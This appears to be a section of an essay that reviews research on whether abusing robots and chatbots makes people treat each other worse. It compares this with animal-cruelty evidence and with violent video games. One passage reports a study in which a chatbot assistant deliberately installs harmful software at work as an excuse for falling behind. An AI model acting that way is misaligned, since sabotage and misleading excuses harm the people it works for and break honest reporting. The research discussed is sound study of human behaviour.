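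Some people rank certain animals above certain humans. The psychologist Richard Topolski and his colleagues asked people in 2013 whom they would save from a runaway bus, and about 40% chose their own pet over a foreign tourist. They may have been moved more by love for that pet than by concern for animals in general. In 2021 Joshua Rottman, Charlie Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos reported three studies with 985 people. Some participants gave animals and ecosystems more moral worth than people from stigmatized groups, while others did the opposite. Both groups had about the same total amount of moral concern. An average correlation between attitudes toward animals and attitudes toward people can hide both groups.

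Evidence from American laws and opinion is more encouraging. In 2019 the political scientists Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino reported that Americans who supported rights for animals were more likely to support rights for disadvantaged human groups. States with stronger protections for animals also tended to protect human rights better. This does not show that one kind of law leads to the other, because a wealthy, liberal state may pass both for the same reasons.

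People who are hostile to minorities may also be hostile to anyone who defends animals. In Britain, Dhont and colleagues asked participants whether the rise of vegetarianism threatened their country's customs. Those who thought so were more prejudiced against ethnic minorities, with a correlation of 0.29, and social dominance again explained most of the link. Many of the people who already disliked immigrants might therefore also oppose the humans who defended the Neanderthals, even if contempt for Neanderthals had not made anyone more prejudiced.

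## Whether mistreating machines changes how people treat each other

Few ethics committees would let volunteers torment dogs to see whether doing so made them crueler to people, but hardly anyone objects to volunteers insulting a chatbot. If the chatbot feels nothing, the insults can harm only humans.

### From Kant's dog to robots

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist in the United States, extended Kant's argument about the old dog to social robots, which are designed to talk to people or keep them company. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, she argued that people respond to lifelike robots much as they do to animals, so hurting a robot could dull their feelings towards living things. At a workshop in 2013, Darling and a colleague let volunteers play with toy robot dinosaurs, then gave them weapons and told them to destroy the toys. The volunteers refused. The organisers then threatened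 to destroy all the dinosaurs unless someone destroyed one, and one man took a hatchet to a dinosaur.

David Levy, a writer on robots, was more concerned about onlookers. He argued in 2009 that people who mistreat robots that seem conscious set a bad example, especially to children, who may learn to treat humans the same way. If he is right, insulting a robot in public does more harm than insulting it in private, and an experiment that follows only the person insulting the robot will miss much of the harm. Mark Coeckelbergh has asked instead how mistreating a robot affects a person's character. He suggests that a robot could have indirect moral standing based on its owner's virtue rather than on anything the robot feels.

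None of these arguments requires the machine to be sentient. Mistreating a toy dinosaur that whimpers could harden its owner even if the whimper is a recording. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether AIs are conscious from whether society believes they are, and they list "human depravity" among four major risks. The indirect argument depends more on what people believe about the machine, or feel in its presence, than on whether it is sentient.

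In a 2018 article, the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio rejected the comparison between hurting animals and hurting robots. They argued that animals can suffer but robots only look as if they do, so evidence about people who hurt animals may not apply to people who hurt robots. A boy who melts a robot cat, for example, may think he is only breaking a toy.

Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the animal studies cannot show whether mistreating machines changes how people treat each other, but the appearance of suffering might still be enough to do harm. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with an animated woman in place of the actor. The volunteers knew she was not real, yet many showed signs of stress when they gave her shocks. People may have to suppress some sympathy to mistreat even a machine, though a single session does not show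 that they have less sympathy afterward.

### A hypothesis in two steps

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, turn the indirect argument into a hypothesis that psychologists can test. They propose that people who credit an AI with a mind treat it more as they would treat a person, and that the way they treat it then carries over to how they treat actual people. They think this happens through schemas, the mental models people use to understand other people and things. Someone who shouts at a chatbot that seems to have feelings may be using his model of a person, which he would not use when shouting at a jammed printer, and shouting at people may then come more easily.

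The first step has the better experimental support. In one study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 48 people watched a film in a room with a robot. The robot brought them food and then asked for help tidying up. Most of them helped, and those who thought the robot was acting of its own accord helped sooner. However, the researchers did not control who thought this, and helpful people may be more inclined to see a mind in a robot.

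Guingrich and Graziano concede that findings on the second step are "limited and sometimes indirect". Some come from a study in which researchers interviewed 18 families with voice assistants at home, following them for 58 weeks on average. Children who gave the device loud, aggressive commands sometimes used the same tone with friends and family. One parent thought her son had learned that shouting worked because Google's assistant responded to it. But the study had no comparison group of families without an assistant, and children in such families also shout at their parents.

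The result of an experiment with 184 people fits the hypothesis less well. Participants played a video game with a partner, whom the researchers described as either a human or a computer, and then had a chance to share game credits with a stranger. People who had played with a helpful "human" were more generous to the stranger. Those who had played with a helpful "computer" expected less in return and gave less, so the machine's kindness did not carry over. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the computer-controlled player did not seem human enough to trigger the right schema. That may be true, but the hypothesis will be hard to refute if every failure can be explained by saying that the machine did not seem human enough. Researchers would need to measure how human a machine seems before they look for carry-over.

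People also disagree about whether abusing machines makes someone more or less aggressive toward other people. The designer Michal Luria has proposed robots that people could attack to relieve their anger, and has built a cushion that shakes as its user stabs it with sharp tools. Guingrich and Graziano call this effect "relief" and its opposite "practice", in which someone who abuses a machine becomes more abusive to people. They think practice is more likely, because research on venting anger suggests that it often makes people more aggressive. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman, angry students who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had annoyed them became angrier than students who sat quietly. This counts against relief, but it also weakens the case for schemas, because people don't think punching bags have minds.

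### After working with a chatbot

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, tested whether dealing with an AI affects how people judge a stranger. Participants worked with the language model GPT-4 for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called "Taylor".

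People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks in both of the team's studies, which recruited 1,261 people in all. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which puts the AI group's average mark at about the 40th percentile of the other group's marks. It persisted when participants believed Taylor would never see the mark. Better jokes in the AI group don't explain the difference, because 946 outside judges found the captions from both groups equally funny.

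These studies did not involve abuse. Participants were more demanding and less warm towards the "AI" than towards Alex, but not clearly less polite. The team did not include a group who worked alone, so it is unclear whether the AI made people harsher or Alex made them kinder. If Alex made them kinder, the danger is that chatbots will replace human company, and treating chatbots better would not help much.

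A later experiment did vary the abuse. Researchers asked volunteers to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or keep a neutral tone while working with it. Volunteers who had blamed the chatbot later used more hostile language towards humans than those who had praised it. This is the most direct test of the second step so far, and it favours practice over relief. But the comparison is between blame and praise, so some of the difference may come from praise making people more polite. The volunteers were also following instructions, and hostile words may have come to mind more easily because they had just spent several minutes writing complaints.

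Deliberate abuse of AI is rare in ordinary use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in about 250,000 conversations with AI and found that 81.5% were blunt, meaning terse commands without a "please", while only 0.9% were rude. If people carry a habit from chatbots into how they treat each other, it is therefore more likely to be bluntness than cruelty. Users may have a reason to be rude, since Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes research in which ruder prompts generally produced more accurate answers. But Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* reports that courtesy can improve performance too. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in the same article, defends courtesy to chatbots for a different reason, as a sign of respect for oneself.

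### When the machine behaves badly

Many of the experiments cited as evidence of carry-over vary how the machine treats people, not how people treat the machine. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them in support of "norm leakage", the spread of habits from conversations with AI to conversations with people. In the largest, by Harrell and Traeger, 4,171 people made over 83,000 decisions in economic games, and those who had met bots that refused to cooperate were later less cooperative with humans. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who had no part in that treatment. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that people became less likely to apologise after talking to a flattering chatbot.

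These results do not show that abusing machines corrupts people, because a person cheated by a bot may trust the next partner less even if he was polite to the bot. They do suggest another way mistreating Neanderthals could harm human society. If Neanderthals cheated humans in return, the humans might cooperate less with one another.

In Kim and McGill's experiments, people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched one move objects. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments of this kind, using both robots and customer service chatbots. The researchers think that when a machine seems to have feelings, people come to see humans as less human. If so, encouraging people to see minds in machines could harm other people even if everyone treated the machines kindly. Costello and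 Hodson, however, found that reading about how animals resemble humans improved attitudes to immigrants. Nobody has compared the two kinds of resemblance in one experiment.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one assistant's wrongdoing changes how people see others like it. In the first study, 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant who either deliberately installed harmful software at work as an excuse for falling behind or did nothing wrong. After reading about the sabotage, participants thought worse of the assistant and of similar assistants in general, and thought both deserved less moral concern. A second study, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. Wrongdoing by the AI still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but wrongdoing by the human did not lower opinions of humans in general.

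This is carry-over from one machine to others, not evidence about how people treat each other. It matters for another species because people might lose some sympathy for all Neanderthals if one attacked a hiker, while nobody would blame all humans for a human murderer.

Using AI can also change how people talk to each other when no one mistreats it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had people answer customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write in either an empathic or a formal style. In later face-to-face interviews, participants' speech showed traces of the AI's language that went beyond the task's vocabulary. In a second experiment, a voice assistant influenced what teams of three or four people talked about, how they understood the task and how close they felt to one another. The effects appeared even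 when people did not trust the assistant. Riedl and colleagues point out that Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that language would spread this way but offered no empirical evidence. The two experiments provide some, but they do not show that cruelty spreads in the same way.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments on whether people take advantage of a machine that treats them well. Participants played games for money, usually ones like the prisoner's dilemma, against either a human or an AI. They expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, so distrust cannot explain why they betrayed it more often than they betrayed humans. They seem to have felt freer to exploit a partner without feelings.

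In a later comparison between countries, the team found this gap in the United States but not in Japan, where participants treated humans and artificial agents about equally well. Americans also felt less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a person, while Japanese participants felt similar guilt about both. The readiness to exploit machines is therefore not a fixed part of human nature. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, abusing a machine should affect conduct towards people more in Japan than in the United States, since people in Japan separate the two less sharply, but nobody seems to have tested this.

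Knowing that a partner is a machine does not always change how much people cooperate. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people saw only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour predicted how much they cooperated, but the label "human" or "AI" did not. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

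None of these studies tested whether people who exploited an AI then cheated humans more. They show only that people who are honest with each other may still cheat a cooperative machine. That alone would be dangerous if humans were relying on trade to keep the peace with powerful AIs.

### Minutes, weeks and years

Most of the experiments measure people's behaviour immediately after a short session. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period might remove the effect they found, and Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how long such effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. Some conversations seem to have longer effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is based on a study of 53 people, 47 of whom the researchers questioned again later. But the study did not involve mistreating the chatbot, which had instructions to argue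 people out of their moral judgements.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

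People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better (a correlation of 0.52 for the size of the effect). Guingrich and Graziano take this as support for their mechanism, but the same people did not show greater changes on the separate questionnaire about social health. A weaker correlation (0.33) also appeared among people who played word games, some of whom credited the game with a mind. People who become absorbed in an activity may simply be more inclined to say that it changed their lives.

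With about 78 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, roughly twice the size of the effect Tey and colleagues found. It also tested friendly conversation rather than mistreatment. Testing mistreatment would require asking people to insult Replika for three weeks and then measuring how they treated their families.

Violent video games provide a much longer record of people repeatedly hurting humanlike figures that feel nothing. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. Those who played violent games more became slightly more physically aggressive, even after allowing for their initial aggression and other differences. The standardized effect was about 0.08, so a teenager at the 84th percentile of violent play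 who would otherwise have been average in aggression would end up at the 53rd percentile.

Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson pooled 28 studies in 2020 and arrived at about 0.06, which would put the same teenager at the 52nd percentile. The two teams disagree less about the size of the effect than about what it means. Prescott and her colleagues think it is real and reliable, while Drummond and his colleagues think such a small effect could come from flawed measurements, and found that better studies tended to produce smaller effects. An experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues supports the sceptics. Adults who played the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months did not become more aggressive than those who played a peaceful game or no game, though the experiment had fewer than 100 participants.

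If abusing a chatbot affects people the way killing a character in a game does, it probably has almost no lasting effect on how they treat each other. Guingrich and Graziano would expect a larger effect, because a chatbot answers in its own words and can seem to know its user, while a game rewards killing and presents it as play. Players are also used to keeping games separate from life, and children who grow up with talking machines may learn to keep how they treat the machines separate too.

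### Victims that people do not believe in

People show some sympathy for mistreated machines. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw someone behave aggressively or neutrally towards a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet. Their average rating of how badly the device was treated was 2.6 in the neutral case and 5.4 in the aggressive one, and their average sympathy for it was 2.9 and 4.3. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports that brain scans show similar patterns of activity when people watch someone abuse a robot and when they watch someone attack a human, though the response to the robot is weaker. What people say about a machine may differ from how they think about it. In a study of 469 people that Guingrich and Graziano cite, many explained a robot's behaviour in terms of beliefs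 and intentions, but this did not predict whether they said it had a mind.

Still, a volunteer who briefly pities a smart speaker does not believe he has wronged it. A soldier who beat a Neanderthal would know that his victim could suffer, so he would have to suppress more sympathy. But he might also feel guilty enough to stop, whereas someone who insults a chatbot feels little guilt that would stop him. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger, and an experiment that could show this would not pass ethical review.

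The remedies for abusing machines and for abusing Neanderthals would also differ. Guingrich and Graziano think no legislature would punish people for abusing chatbots, so they would rather have companies design machines that do not reward abuse. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and now says it will not respond. Humans could not redesign Neanderthals in this way, so a government that wanted to keep people from forming the same habits would have to restrict people's behavior instead.
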